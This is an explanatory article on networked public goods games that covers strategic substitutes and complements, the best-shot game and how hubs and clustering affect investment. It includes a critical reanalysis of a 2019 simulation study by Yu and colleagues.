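# Hubs, clustering and free-riding in networked public goods games

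## What is a networked public goods game, and what do hubs and clustering measure?

A networked public goods game is a mathematical model in which people connected in a network each decide whether to contribute to something that also benefits their neighbours. Each player's payoff depends on their own choice and those of their direct neighbours. Economists and computer scientists use these games to study goods with local benefits, such as vaccination, shared information or a village's experience with a new crop. Much of the research is about how the network's structure affects the number of people who contribute. Two features of that structure are hubs, which are players with far more neighbours than average, and clustering, which is the tendency of a player's neighbours to be neighbours of one another. Their effect depends on whether one person's contribution weakens or strengthens a neighbour's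 reason to contribute.

### The payoff and the investment rule

*Computing Equilibria in Binary Networked Public Goods Games* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) uses crime reporting as one example to motivate the model. A resident who sees a burglary can call the police or keep quiet. Only the caller spends the time and faces any danger, but the neighbours also benefit if crime falls as a result. Parents deciding whether to vaccinate a child face the same kind of choice, with herd immunity as the shared benefit.

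Call a resident who reports an investor. Write x = 1 for a player who invests and x = 0 for one who does not, and let n be the number of that player's neighbours who invest. The player's payoff is

g(x + n) − c·x

where c is the cost of investing and g is the value of having that many investors in one's neighbourhood, oneself included. The function g never decreases, so a neighbour's investment never does any harm. An investor receives g(n + 1) − c and a non-investor receives g(n). Investing is therefore at least as good as not investing when

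g(n + 1) − g(n) ≥ c.

The left-hand side is the marginal benefit of investing. If it exactly equals c, the player is indifferent; the examples below avoid such ties.

g depends on the number of investing neighbours, not their proportion. A resident with three reporting neighbours out of three has the same incentive as one with three out of thirty. Some other network games depend on proportions. *Games on Networks* (Jackson and Zenou, 2012) gives the example of a majority game, in which a player wants to do whatever more than half of their neighbours do. The difference matters for hubs because a player with thirty neighbours will reach a count of three much more easily than a majority.

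### Substitutes and complements

The function g is concave if each additional investor adds less than the one before. For example, one phone call may be enough to bring a patrol car, and a fifth call changes little. g is convex if each additional investor adds more than the one before. The police may ignore a single witness to gang violence but open an investigation once several come forward.

The table gives an example of each. For zero to five investors, the concave g takes the values 0, 16, 24, 28, 30 and 31, and the convex g takes the values 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31. The cost is 6 in both cases.

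| Investing neighbours (n) | Marginal benefit, concave g | Choice | Marginal benefit, convex g | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | invest | 1 | do not invest |
| 1 | 8 | invest | 2 | do not invest |
| 2 | 4 | do not invest | 4 | do not invest |
| 3 | 2 | do not invest | 8 | invest |
| 4 | 1 | do not invest | 16 | invest |

With the concave function, a player invests only if at most one neighbour does. With the convex function, a player invests only if at least three neighbours do. Economists call investments strategic substitutes in the first case and strategic complements in the second.

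In general, if one more neighbour invests, the marginal benefit of investing changes from g(n + 1) − g(n) to g(n + 2) − g(n + 1), a difference of g(n + 2) − 2g(n + 1) + g(n). This difference is negative when g is strictly concave and positive when g is strictly convex. *Network Games* (Galeotti, Goyal and colleagues, 2006) makes the same distinction in a more general model, where players may also choose how much to invest.

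In both columns of the table, a player is better off with more investing neighbours, but the effect on the player's own incentive to invest differs. Under substitutes, having more investing neighbours gives the player a reason to stop investing, which is the simplest form of free-riding. Under complements it does not, and the usual problem is that too few people invest to make investing worthwhile for anyone else.

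### Equilibrium, and how players get there

An equilibrium is a pattern of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. Suppose five residents all know one another and have the convex payoffs in the table. If all five report, each has four reporting neighbours and wants to continue. If nobody reports, nobody wants to be the first. Both patterns are equilibria, and the payoffs alone do not determine which one occurs.

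One way to settle this is to specify a starting pattern and let the players adjust. In best-response dynamics, players take turns, and each switches to whichever choice gives the higher payoff given what their neighbours are currently doing. The process stops if it reaches an equilibrium.

*Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks* (2026) notes that games of substitutes in general are not guaranteed to have an equilibrium, or to have only one. In *When are complements and substitutes dual?*, Neary (2026) shows that every two-choice game of substitutes has an equilibrium if the network is bipartite, meaning that its players divide into two groups with links only between the groups. On any other network, Neary can construct a game of substitutes with no equilibrium.

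That construction, however, requires players who care much more about one particular neighbour than about the rest. In the game defined above, all neighbours count equally, and an equilibrium always exists. Suppose every player wants to invest when at most k neighbours do. We can score each pattern of choices as follows: k + ½ points for every investor, minus one point for every link between two investors. When a player with n investing neighbours starts to invest, the score changes by k + ½ − n, which is positive exactly when n is at most k. When the player stops, the change has the opposite sign. Every switch that benefits the player who makes it therefore raises the score by at least half a point. The score cannot rise forever, so the switching must end, and it ends at an equilibrium. For complements, the same argument works with the signs reversed.

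The argument fails in a population that mixes the two types. Yu and colleagues give a two-player example in which A wants to invest only if B does, and B wants to invest only if A does not, so one of them always wants to change.

### The best-shot game

The best-shot game is the extreme case of substitutes. In it, g(0) = 0 and g equals 1 for any larger number, with a cost between 0 and 1. The first investor in a neighbourhood supplies the whole benefit and a second adds nothing, so a player invests exactly when no neighbour does. One example is a book that friends can lend to one another. Dall'Asta, Pin and Ramezanpour (2010), in *Optimal equilibria of the best shot game*, suggest municipalities that would each like a library or fire brigade nearby but have no use for two.

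A maximal independent set is a set of players in which no two are neighbours and everyone outside the set has a neighbour in it. *Statistical Mechanics of maximal independent sets* (Dall'Asta, Pin and Ramezanpour, 2009) explains that the investors in any best-shot equilibrium form such a set, and that every such set gives an equilibrium.

In any equilibrium, no two investors are neighbours, because either could stop, save c and still enjoy the other's good. Every non-investor has at least one investing neighbour, because a player without one would gain 1 − c by investing. The investors therefore form a maximal independent set, since adding any non-investor would put two neighbours in it. Conversely, if exactly the members of a maximal independent set invest, the result is an equilibrium because nobody gains by changing. A member has no investing neighbour and would lose 1 − c by stopping.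 A non-member already has an investing neighbour, so starting to invest would lose c and gain nothing.

According to *Classifying Convergence Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games* (2021), players reach one of these equilibria within two rounds of best responses, whatever pattern they start from. After everyone has moved once, no two neighbours can both be investing, because the later mover would have seen the other's investment and chosen not to invest. In the second round, players without an investing neighbour start investing. Existing investors keep investing, because none of their neighbours has a reason to start.

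Dall'Asta and colleagues point out that the number of equilibria generally grows exponentially with the number of players. Simple procedures find one easily, but finding the one with the fewest or the most investors is NP-hard, so it can be infeasible on a large network. A simulation therefore measures the share of investors in the equilibria that its procedure happens to reach, which may be far from either extreme.

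### Measuring hubs and clustering

A player's degree is the number of neighbours they have. The degree distribution gives the fraction of players with each degree, and the mean degree is the average over all players. Since every link adds one to the degree of two players, the mean degree is twice the number of links divided by the number of players. Degree heterogeneity is the spread of the distribution, and the variance is a simple measure of it.

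A player's clustering coefficient is the fraction of pairs of their neighbours who are also neighbours of each other. The network's clustering coefficient is the average over all players. A player with fewer than two neighbours has no pairs and scores zero under the convention in *The structure and function of complex networks*, a widely used review.

A five-player star and a five-player clique are opposite extremes. In the star, one hub is linked to four outer players, who have no links to each other. The degrees are 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, with a mean of 8/5 = 1.6. The average squared degree is 20/5 = 4, so the variance is 4 − 1.6² = 1.44. The hub has six pairs of neighbours, none of them linked, so clustering is zero. In the clique, every player is linked to all the others, so all degrees are 4 and the variance is zero. Each player's six pairs of neighbours are all linked, so clustering is one.

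The lower rows of the table apply the investment rules from above to these networks.

| | Five-player star | Five-player clique |
|---|---|---|
| Links | 4 | 10 |
| Mean degree | 1.6 | 4 |
| Variance of degree | 1.44 | 0 |
| Clustering coefficient | 0 | 1 |
| Investors, best-shot game | 1 or 4 | 1 |
| Investors, concave example | 4 | 2 |
| Investors, convex example | 0 | 0 or 5 |

The five-player star has two best-shot equilibria. Either the hub invests and everyone else free-rides, or the outer players all invest and the hub free-rides, so the share of investors can be 20% or 80% in the same network. *Games Played on Networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2015) uses the same star to illustrate this.

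The star also shows how close substitutes and complements can be when there is no clustering. It is bipartite, with the hub on one side and the outer players on the other. Swapping the names of the two actions for the outer players only turns the best-shot game into a game of complements, in which everyone wants to match their neighbours. Neary proves that this kind of relabelling works only on bipartite networks. A single triangle rules it out, because three mutual neighbours cannot all be on opposite sides. So on any network with some clustering, the two kinds of incentive differ by more than the names of the actions. Even on the star, the relabelling does not preserve the share of investors, since it renames some of them as non-investors.

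The clustering coefficient has a second common definition, which can give very different values. It is three times the number of triangles in the whole network divided by the number of connected triples, where a connected triple is a player together with two of that player's neighbours. This definition gives hubs more weight because they are at the centre of more triples, whereas the first gives a player with two neighbours as much weight as one with two hundred. For a network of film actors who have appeared together, *The structure and function of complex networks* lists 0.78 by the first definition and 0.20 by the second.

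### Four kinds of model network

Researchers who want many large networks with known properties generate them by recipe. Four recipes recur in work on public goods games.

In a random regular network, everyone has the same degree and the links are otherwise random. This lack of degree heterogeneity makes it a natural baseline.

In an Erdős–Rényi random network, each possible link exists independently with the same probability p. Degrees follow a bell-like distribution around the mean, so very large hubs are rare. Two neighbours of the same player are no more likely to be linked than any other two players, so the clustering coefficient is p, as *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* notes. With 1,001 players and a mean degree of 10, the coefficient is 0.01.

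The Barabási–Albert model produces hubs. Players arrive one at a time, and each newcomer forms m links to existing players, with a preference for those who already have many. The mean degree ends up close to 2m. The degree distribution follows a power law, meaning that the fraction of players with degree k is roughly proportional to k^(−r). Networks with this property are called scale-free. A lower exponent r means more and bigger hubs. For example, players with 100 neighbours are a thousand times rarer than players with 10 if r is 3, but only a hundred times rarer if r is 2.

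The Watts–Strogatz method produces clustering. It starts with players in a ring, each linked to the k nearest, so adjacent players share many neighbours. It then redirects each link, with some probability, to a random player. Redirecting a few links gives a small-world network, which keeps much of the clustering but has short paths between distant players. Redirecting more links destroys the clustering.

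The last two models each produce either hubs or clustering, but not both. *Characteristics of Preferentially Attached Network Grown from Small World* (2015) observes that Watts–Strogatz networks have degree distributions much like those of a random network, while Barabási–Albert networks have relatively little clustering. Yu and colleagues could therefore simulate investment on Barabási–Albert networks to study hubs and on Watts–Strogatz networks to study clustering, although many real social networks have both.

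### Why mean degree has to stay fixed

In the concave example above, the star has four investors and the clique has two. The clique also has two and a half times as many links, so we can't tell from this example whether the difference comes from the star's hub, the clique's clustering or the number of links.

The number of links alone can change the outcome. If a large population is divided into separate cliques and everyone plays the best-shot game, each clique has exactly one investor, so a third of the population invests when cliques have three players and a tenth when they have ten. Clustering is 1 and degree heterogeneity is zero in both cases; only the mean degree differs, at 2 and 9 respectively. Under complements, more links can instead increase investment. With the convex payoffs from the first table, a player needs three investing neighbours to invest, so nobody can invest in cliques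 of three, but everyone can in cliques of four.

For complements, this is an instance of a general result from Jackson and Zenou. If a player's threshold does not rise with degree, as is true here, then for any equilibrium on the original network, the network with added links has an equilibrium in which at least the same players invest. No such rule holds for individual links under substitutes. Galeotti and colleagues take two stars with five outer players each and start from the best-shot equilibrium in which only the two hubs invest. This remains an equilibrium if one hub is linked to an outer player of the other star. But if the hubs are linked to each other, they can no longer both invest. Every equilibrium then has six or ten investors, whereas the original network also had one with only two. A comparison that lets the number of links vary may therefore pick up effects unrelated to the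 feature under study.

To vary hubs without changing the number of links, researchers can spread out the degrees around a constant mean. Pond, Magsarjav and colleagues (2020) do this in *Complex Contagion Features without Social Reinforcement*, a study of how information spreads. Half their players have one degree and half another, and the two degrees always add up to the same number. With a mean of 5, for instance, everyone can have five neighbours, or half can have two and half eight. The second arrangement raises the variance of the degrees from 0 to 9.

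If the smallest degree in a scale-free network stays the same, lowering the exponent of its power law adds links as well as making the hubs bigger. In a large network, the mean degree is approximately (r − 1)/(r − 2) times the smallest degree, where r is the exponent. Lowering the exponent from 3 to 2.5 therefore raises the mean from two to three times the smallest degree, which gives the network 50% more links.

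Dall'Asta and colleagues avoid the problem in a small comparison. They list every best-shot equilibrium on two networks of 20 players, both with a mean degree of 4. The number of investors ranges from 4 to 8 on the regular network and from 4 to 12 on the scale-free network. The number of links cannot explain the wider range. However, they compare only one network of each kind, and the same generation methods produced others with completely different distributions of equilibria, so a reliable comparison needs many networks of each kind.

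Clustering is harder to isolate, because most ways of changing it also change the degrees. On the Watts–Strogatz ring before any redirection, going from four neighbours each to six raises the clustering coefficient from 0.5 to 0.6, but it also increases the number of links by half. Redirecting links at a constant k keeps the mean degree fixed but makes degrees less equal and shortens the paths between players. *A network with tunable clustering, degree correlation and degree distribution* (2012) uses a different model, built from households, and reports that changing household sizes to alter clustering also alters the degree distribution and the tendency of well-connected players to link to one another.

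A cleaner method keeps every player's degree fixed. It replaces two links, A–B and C–D, with A–D and C–B. All four players have as many neighbours as before, but any triangle that used the old links is gone. Pond and colleagues apply many such swaps to real networks and compare the result with the original. Rewiring can also create triangles. The algorithm in *Evolving Clustered Random Networks* (2008) does this without changing any player's degree, including in scale-free networks with a mean degree of 5.

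## What happened to investment in simulated scale-free and small-world networks?

Yu and colleagues simulated the game on three scale-free networks, to vary the hubs, and on three small-world networks, to vary the clustering. Under complements, the share of players who invested rose with more hubs and with more clustering, while under substitutes it fell in both cases. The simulations are a short part of a paper mainly about how hard it is to compute equilibria, and gaps and errors in the paper's account of them limit how far the result can be relied on.

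### The players' payoffs

In the examples so far, all players had the same cost and benefit function g, but in the simulation both vary between players. Each player's cost c is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The benefit function is g = λh, where λ is another random number between 0 and 1 and h is a base function. A player with λ = 0.8 gains four times as much from each additional investor as a player with λ = 0.2 and the same h.

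The base function determines the type of incentive. If x is the number of investors in a player's neighbourhood, the player included, then

- for complements, h(x) = αx^β
- for substitutes, h(x) = αβ log(x + 1).

Here α is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and β is 1.2, 1.5 or 2. The first function is convex because β is greater than 1, and the second is concave. Each player has the convex function with probability γ. Investments are complements for every player when γ = 1 and substitutes when γ = 0, and values in between give a mixed population.

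The paper puts a minus sign in front of both these formulas. With the minus signs, each additional investor would make the neighbourhood worse off and nobody would pay to invest, yet the paper reports plenty of investment. It also pairs convex functions with substitutes and concave ones with complements, the reverse of the usual pairing in the work by Galeotti and colleagues that it cites. Finally, it defines γ as the probability of a concave function but says in the same sentence that a higher γ means more players with convex functions.

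Removing the minus signs resolves all of these inconsistencies. A minus sign turns a convex function into a concave one, so the odd labels fit the functions as printed. Without the signs, both functions increase, the usual labels apply, and γ = 1 gives the high investment that Yu and colleagues describe and attribute to convexity. A later revision of the paper, which cites work from December 2020, still has the labels reversed.

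The paper's expression log(x + 1)^β is also ambiguous. It could mean [log(x + 1)]^β or log[(x + 1)^β], which equals β log(x + 1). The first reading is not always concave. With β = 2 and α = 1, the first investor would add 0.48 and the second 0.73. Under that reading, a higher β would also make players with no investing neighbours less willing to invest, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that raising β increases investment. The calculations below therefore use the second reading, with natural logarithms.

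### How likely a player is to invest

With these payoffs we can work out the probability that a randomly chosen player with n investing neighbours wants to invest. Let a = h(n + 1) − h(n), the amount the player's own investment would add to the base function. The player invests when λa ≥ c.

We can treat λ and c as the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a random point in the unit square. The player invests if the point lies on or below the line c = aλ. If a is at most 1, the region below the line is a triangle with base 1 and height a, so the probability of investing is a/2. If a is greater than 1, the line reaches the top of the square at λ = 1/a. The region above the line is a triangle with area 1/(2a), so the probability of investing is 1 − 1/(2a).

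For complements with α = 0.9 and β = 2, a player with one investing neighbour has a = 0.9 × (2² − 1²) = 2.7, so the probability is 1 − 1/5.4, or about 0.81. The table gives the probabilities for the highest and lowest parameter values in the simulation.

| Investing neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements, α = 0.9, β = 2 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Substitutes, α = 0.9, β = 2 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
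| Complements, α = 0.1, β = 1.2 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Substitutes, α = 0.1, β = 1.2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Under complements, a fraction α/2 of players invest even if none of their neighbours does, whatever the value of β. At the high values, this is almost half of the players. Unlike the five residents in the earlier example, a large simulated population therefore includes some players with a low enough cost and a high enough λ to invest before any neighbour does.

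At the low values of α and β, the network has little influence on what players do. Under complements, ten investing neighbours raise the probability of investing from 5% to only 10%. Any effect of hubs or clustering should therefore appear mostly at the higher values.

### The algorithm and the Facebook network

Yu and colleagues find equilibria with a version of best-response dynamics. The program starts from a random pattern of choices, which the players then revise in numerical order. It also calculates ε, the most that any player could still gain by switching. After several passes, it keeps the pattern with the lowest ε, and it repeats the procedure until it finds an exact equilibrium or the pattern more or less stops changing.

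They simulated 1,000 games for each value of γ. When everyone had complements or everyone had substitutes, the program always found an exact equilibrium. This is possible even though costs and benefits now vary, because the scoring argument from the previous section still holds if the score uses each player's own cut-off number of investing neighbours. Mixed populations may have no equilibrium, but the program found patterns that came close. No player could gain as much as 0.02 by switching, on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1. The comparisons of networks use only the two unmixed populations.

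The order of moves may affect which equilibrium the program reaches. In a network grown by preferential attachment, the earliest arrivals usually become the hubs, so if the program numbers players by arrival, the hubs revise their choices first.

The baseline is a network of Facebook friendships with 88,234 links. The paper gives it 4,093 players, but SNAP, the Stanford collection that supplies the data, lists 4,039, so the paper has probably transposed two digits. The mean degree is about 44 and the clustering coefficient is 0.61. SNAP built the network by combining several users' friend lists and linking each of those users to everyone on their list. This created some hubs in a network that is also highly clustered, so results from it cannot separate the effects of hubs from those of clustering.

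On this network, relatively few players invested under substitutes, but many did under complements, particularly when α and β were large. Higher values of either parameter raised investment in both populations. Yu and colleagues explain the high investment under complements as a cascade, in which each new investor gives others a stronger reason to join until most of the community invests.

A rough mean-field calculation, which ignores clustering, gives similar results. Suppose that everyone has 44 neighbours and that each neighbour invests independently with probability s, the share of the population that invests. The number of investing neighbours then follows a binomial distribution. Averaging the response probabilities over that distribution gives the share of players who want to invest, which must equal s in equilibrium. For α = 0.9 and β = 2, the equilibrium share is about 13% under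 substitutes and over 99% under complements. For α = 0.1 and β = 1.2, it is about 3% under substitutes and 8% under complements.

So the large difference between the two types of incentive follows from the payoffs, as long as α and β are large enough and players have many neighbours. It does not depend on anything unusual about the Facebook network.

### More hubs and more clustering

Yu and colleagues study hubs by comparing three artificial networks that they describe as Barabási–Albert networks, with different power-law exponents. They study clustering by comparing three artificial small-world networks with different clustering coefficients.

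| Feature | Values tested | Investment under complements | Investment under substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hubs (lower exponent) | 2.7167, 2.2789, 2.0374 | rises | falls |
| More clustering (higher coefficient) | 0.3667, 0.3893, 0.4070 | rises | falls |

Their explanation for hubs under complements is that a hub's decision to invest encourages many others to do the same. Under substitutes, they say that more high-degree players lead to more free-riders. Their reasoning for clustering is similar. A denser local network lets an investor encourage more neighbours under complements, but allows more free-riding under substitutes.

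Yu and colleagues present these results as heat maps of the share of investors at different values of α and β. They describe each result as an "overall" trend, which allows for exceptions at particular values, and they do not quantify any of the four effects in the text.

Each comparison also includes only three networks. The table lists their exponents and clustering coefficients to four decimal places, which suggests that these were measured on particular networks the program had generated. Running a thousand games on one network averages out the random variation in players' costs and benefits, but not the random variation in the network's structure, which made a large difference in the 20-player networks of Dall'Asta and colleagues.

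### Did the number of links change as well?

The most serious gap is that the table of artificial networks omits mean degree, the average number of neighbours per player. It lists only the exponent or the clustering coefficient for each network. As the previous section showed, more links can change investment without any change in hubs or clustering.

The standard Barabási–Albert model always produces an exponent of about 3 in a large network. *Egocentric Network Exploration for Immersive Analytics* (2021), a study of network visualisation that used a standard software version of the model, gives that figure. Yet the three networks here have exponents between 2.04 and 2.72. According to *agent based evolutionary game dynamics*, an online book about simulating games, the model's only parameter is the number of links added with each new node. If Yu and colleagues varied this number and then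 estimated an exponent from each finished network, they also varied the mean degree. They may instead have used a modified model that can produce lower exponents.

A modified model could still change the number of links. If the three networks had the same smallest degree, then by the formula in the previous section, their mean degrees would be about 2.4, 4.6 and 28 times that number in a very large network. The last figure depends on hubs too large for a smaller network. With 4,000 players, we can cut off the distribution at the degree that only about one player would be expected to exceed, which reduces the multiples to about 2.3, 3.8 and 7.2. The network with the most hubs would then have about three times as many links as the one with the fewest hubs.

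Clustering raises the same difficulty. Let d be the number of neighbours in the original ring and p the probability of redirecting each link. *The structure and function of complex networks* gives a formula for the clustering coefficient that, in this notation, is

C = 3(d − 2)/(4(d − 1)) × (1 − p)³.

The first part is the clustering of the ring before any links are redirected. The second is the probability that all three links of a triangle stay in place.

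The three networks could therefore differ in how many links the program redirected or in how many neighbours everyone started with. If everyone starts with four neighbours, redirecting 9.8%, 8.0% and 6.6% of the links gives exactly the reported clustering coefficients. If the program redirects 15.1% of links in each network but starts with six, eight and ten neighbours, the formula gives 0.367, 0.393 and 0.408, while the reported values are 0.367, 0.389 and 0.407. This close match does not prove that the number of neighbours varied, because random variation between networks could easily hide the difference between the two methods. But if it did vary this way, the most clustered network would have two-thirds more links than the least clustered.

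An increase in links of that size would by itself produce the reported pattern. The next table applies the mean-field calculation to networks where every player has six neighbours and networks where every player has ten. The calculation leaves out clustering, and all players in a network have the same degree, so only the number of links changes.

| Share of investors | 6 neighbours | 10 neighbours |
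|---|---|---|
| Complements, α = 0.5, β = 1.5 | 68% | 76% |
| Complements, α = 0.9, β = 2 | 96% | 97% |
| Substitutes, α = 0.5, β = 1.5 | 17% | 15% |
| Substitutes, α = 0.9, β = 2 | 31% | 26% |

Investment rises under complements and falls under substitutes, as Yu and colleagues report for clustering. The percentages are approximate because a player's neighbours also react to that player's choice, but the directions make sense because someone with more neighbours tends to have more investing neighbours. This strengthens the reason to invest under complements and weakens it under substitutes. The same mechanism could be at work in the scale-free networks if those with more hubs also had more links.

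A related weakness is that the explanation for the clustering result fits an increase in links better than an increase in clustering. It refers to a "denser" local network in which an investor influences more neighbours. But if clustering rises while degrees stay the same, an investor has the same number of neighbours, and more of them are linked to one another.

Even if the number of links did stay constant, the simulation tested a very narrow range of clustering, from 0.3667 to 0.4070. For a player with four neighbours, who form six pairs, that means about 2.4 pairs know each other instead of 2.2. The simulation could have covered almost everything from 0.5 down to zero, with the same mean degree, by redirecting anywhere from none to all of the links in a ring where each player starts with four neighbours. The Facebook network's clustering, 0.61, is well above the range tested.

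The hub result covers a wider range, but its explanation under substitutes is incomplete. Many people can free-ride on a hub only if the hub invests, and with these payoffs hubs seldom do. Even with α = 0.9 and β = 2, a hub with 100 neighbours, 30 of whom invest, has only about a 3% chance of wanting to invest. If it doesn't invest, its neighbours get nothing from it and have to rely on one another. This could leave more investors than there would be without the hub, as in the star where the four outer players all invest.

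## When contributions are substitutes, do hubs lower or raise the share of investors?

Yu and colleagues attribute the fall in investment when contributions are substitutes to free-riding, which they say increases with the number of high-degree players. This explanation combines the claim that hubs free-ride with the claim that hubs lower the share of investors in the whole network. Theory largely supports the first claim, but the second doesn't follow from it. In most of the calculations below, hubs raise the share of investors if the number of links stays the same.

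### A single hub

The best-shot game on a star network has two equilibria. Either only the centre invests or all the outer players do, and the second is much easier to reach.

Suppose ten players form a star, nobody invests at first, and they choose one at a time in random order. With probability 1/10, the centre goes first. It invests, and the nine outer players then free-ride. Otherwise an outer player goes first and invests. The centre now has an investing neighbour and stays out, so all nine outer players end up investing. The expected number of investors is

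1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 9 = 8.2.

Ten players in a line make a good comparison, because they also have nine links and no clustering, but no hub. Let f(n) be the expected number of investors in a line of n players who choose in random order. Whoever goes first invests, which rules out that player's neighbours and leaves two shorter lines. Averaging over the possible first movers gives

f(n) = 1 + (2/n) × [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(n − 2)],

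with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. Working upwards from there gives f(10) = 4.6. Rearranging the same nine links into a star therefore raises the expected share of investors from 46% to 82%.

The star's result depends on the order of moves. If nobody invests at first and the centre always moves first, the centre is the only player who ever invests. With a random starting pattern, which Yu and colleagues use, moving first makes little difference. If each outer player starts out investing with probability ½, the centre has at least one investing neighbour 511 times out of 512, and so free-rides.

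### When players know only their own degree

Galeotti and colleagues get a single prediction by assuming that players know less about the network. Each player knows how many neighbours they will have, but not who those neighbours are or how many neighbours each of them has. Someone deciding whether to get a flu vaccine, for example, may have a good idea of how many people they will meet over the year without knowing which ones.

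In the best-shot game, let q be the probability that any given neighbour invests. In the simplest version of the model, q is the same for every neighbour and does not depend on the player's own degree. A player with k neighbours then has no investing neighbour with probability (1 − q)^k. Investing gives a certain payoff of 1 − c. Not investing gives 1 if at least one neighbour invests and 0 otherwise, which is worth 1 − (1 − q)^k on average. The player therefore invests when

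(1 − q)^k ≥ c.

The left-hand side shrinks as k grows, so players below a threshold degree invest, players above it free-ride, and players exactly at it may choose at random. There is only one such equilibrium, because a higher threshold would make neighbours more likely to invest and so give players near the threshold less reason to. On the star, this leaves only the outcome in which the centre free-rides.

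Galeotti and colleagues prove the same result for other two-choice games of substitutes, provided that players with more neighbours do not tend to have better-connected neighbours. This condition matters because a hub linked mostly to other hubs would be surrounded by free-riders and might have to invest. The prediction is also weaker if players know their neighbours' degrees as well as their own. There is still an equilibrium in which having more neighbours makes a player less likely to invest, other things equal, but there can be other equilibria without this pattern.

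### Denser and more unequal networks

One example shows what happens when players have more neighbours. Investing costs c = 25/64, or about 0.39. At first, half of all neighbours have degree 1 and half have degree 2. Players with degree 1 invest and players with degree 2 do not, so a neighbour invests with probability q = 1/2. This is an equilibrium because the chance that no neighbour invests is 1/2 for a player with one neighbour, which is more than c, and 1/4 for a player with two, which is less.

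Now suppose that half of all neighbours have degree 2 and half have degree 3. If all the players with degree 2 invested, q would again be 1/2 and none of them would want to invest. If none invested, all of them would want to. They must therefore be indifferent, so (1 − q)² = 25/64 and q = 3/8. Since only half of all neighbours have degree 2, three quarters of the players with degree 2 must invest. The threshold has risen from 1 to 2, yet a neighbour is less likely to invest than before.

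These proportions describe neighbours, and they differ from those in the whole population because a player with two links is twice as likely as a player with one to be at the other end of a given link. If half of all neighbours have degree 1 and half have degree 2, two thirds of the population must have degree 1. By the same calculation, three fifths of the population have degree 2 in the second case. The share of investors therefore falls from 67% to 3/5 × 3/4 = 45%.

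Galeotti and colleagues generalise part of this example. If neighbours' degrees rise, the threshold rises or stays the same, so a player of any given degree is at least as likely to invest. But a neighbour of a player at the threshold becomes less likely to invest, because more neighbours now have high degrees. The theorem does not cover the share of investors in the whole population. Adding links everywhere also does not guarantee that neighbours' degrees rise. For example, if half the population has degree 2 and half has degree 10, a neighbour has degree 10 with probability 5/6. Raising the lower degree from 2 to 8 reduces this probability to 5/9.

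Their results don't give a single direction for the effect of more unequal degrees, which depends on how many neighbours the change moves across the threshold. Suppose c = 25/64 again and everyone has four neighbours. In equilibrium (1 − q)⁴ = 25/64, so q ≈ 0.21 and about 21% of players invest. If instead three quarters of the players have two neighbours and the rest have ten, the mean degree is still 4, but all the players with two neighbours invest and the hubs free-ride, so the share of investors rises to 75%.

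When the cost of investing, c, is very low, a spread in degrees can lower the share of investors instead. With c = 0.01 and two neighbours each, 90% of players invest, since few will risk going without the good to avoid such a small cost. If half of them have one neighbour and half have three, everyone with one neighbour invests, but only 71% of those with three do. The overall share falls to 86% because players with three neighbours can rely more on others, while the share among those with one neighbour can rise only from 90% to 100%.

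### When players can see what their neighbours do

In the model of Galeotti and colleagues, players choose without seeing anyone else's choice. *Influence networks and public goods* (López-Pintado, 2017) instead studies best-response dynamics in which players of the best-shot game revise their choices at random times after observing their current neighbours. To keep the mathematics manageable, the model redraws the network at random every period while keeping each player's degree fixed. This makes it a mean-field model, which leaves out clustering.

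Let θ be the probability that a link leads to an investor. A player with d neighbours sees no investor among them with probability (1 − θ)^d. Anyone who sees no investor chooses to invest, and anyone who sees one chooses not to, whatever they were doing before. The fraction of degree-d players who invest therefore settles at

(1 − θ)^d.

This gives a second reason to expect hubs to free-ride, but there is no sharp threshold. Some players of every degree invest, and the fraction who invest falls as degree rises.

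To find θ, we average (1 − θ)^d over all players, weighting each player by the number of links that lead to them. López-Pintado's links run in one direction, since one person can read another's website without being read in return. In one case of the model, a player who observes twice as many people is also observed twice as often. This matches two-way links, where a player's chance of being at the other end of a link is proportional to their degree. With these weights, the equation for θ has exactly one solution. The share of investors is then the average of (1 − θ)^d over all players, each counted once.

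If everyone has degree 4, the two averages are the same and the equation is θ = (1 − θ)⁴. Its solution is 0.276, so 27.6% of players invest.

Now let three quarters of the players have degree 2 and one quarter degree 10. The mean is still 4, but five eighths of all links lead to hubs, because hubs have 2.5 of every 4 link ends. The equation becomes

θ = 3/8 × (1 − θ)² + 5/8 × (1 − θ)¹⁰,

which gives θ = 0.248. About 57% of the players with degree 2 invest and 6% of the hubs do, for an overall share of about 44%. The hubs free-ride, yet the share of investors is much higher than in the network without hubs. If everyone has degree 8 instead, the share drops to about 19%. More links and more unequal degrees therefore have opposite effects in these examples.

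### Is this true of any spread in degrees?

López-Pintado's own result on unequal degrees is that spreading out the degrees around a constant mean raises θ, the chance that a link leads to an investor, if the smallest degree is high enough. For the two-way case, the condition is that 1 − e^(−2/m), where m is the smallest degree, is no larger than the average of e^(−2d/m) over the degrees d of neighbours. No neighbour has a degree below m, so that average is at most e^(−2), or 0.135. The condition therefore fails whenever anyone has fewer than 14 neighbours. It fails in the example above, where θ falls from 0.276 to 0.248 while the share of investors rises.

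López-Pintado notes that the effect on the share of investors might depend on other details of the degree distribution. But in this model we can show that, for the same mean degree, a network with unequal degrees always has a higher share of investors than one in which everyone has the same degree.

Let s be the share when everyone has the mean degree m, so that s = (1 − s)^m. In the unequal network, the share of investors must be greater than θ, because links lead to hubs more often than to other players, and hubs invest less. There are then two possibilities:

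- If θ is greater than s, the share of investors is greater still, so it also exceeds s.
- If θ is at most s, a player with exactly m neighbours would invest with probability (1 − θ)^m, which is at least s. As d rises, (1 − θ)^d falls steeply at first and then levels off, so its average over unequal degrees is higher than its value at the mean. The share of investors therefore exceeds s in this case too.

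The argument compares an unequal network with a perfectly equal one. It does not show that investment always rises when an already unequal network becomes more unequal, and all three of Yu and colleagues' scale-free networks were unequal to begin with.

A more general result holds if everyone is equally visible, however many people they observe. θ is then the share of investors, and López-Pintado's condition always holds, so any spread in the number of people that players observe raises the share, whatever the starting point.

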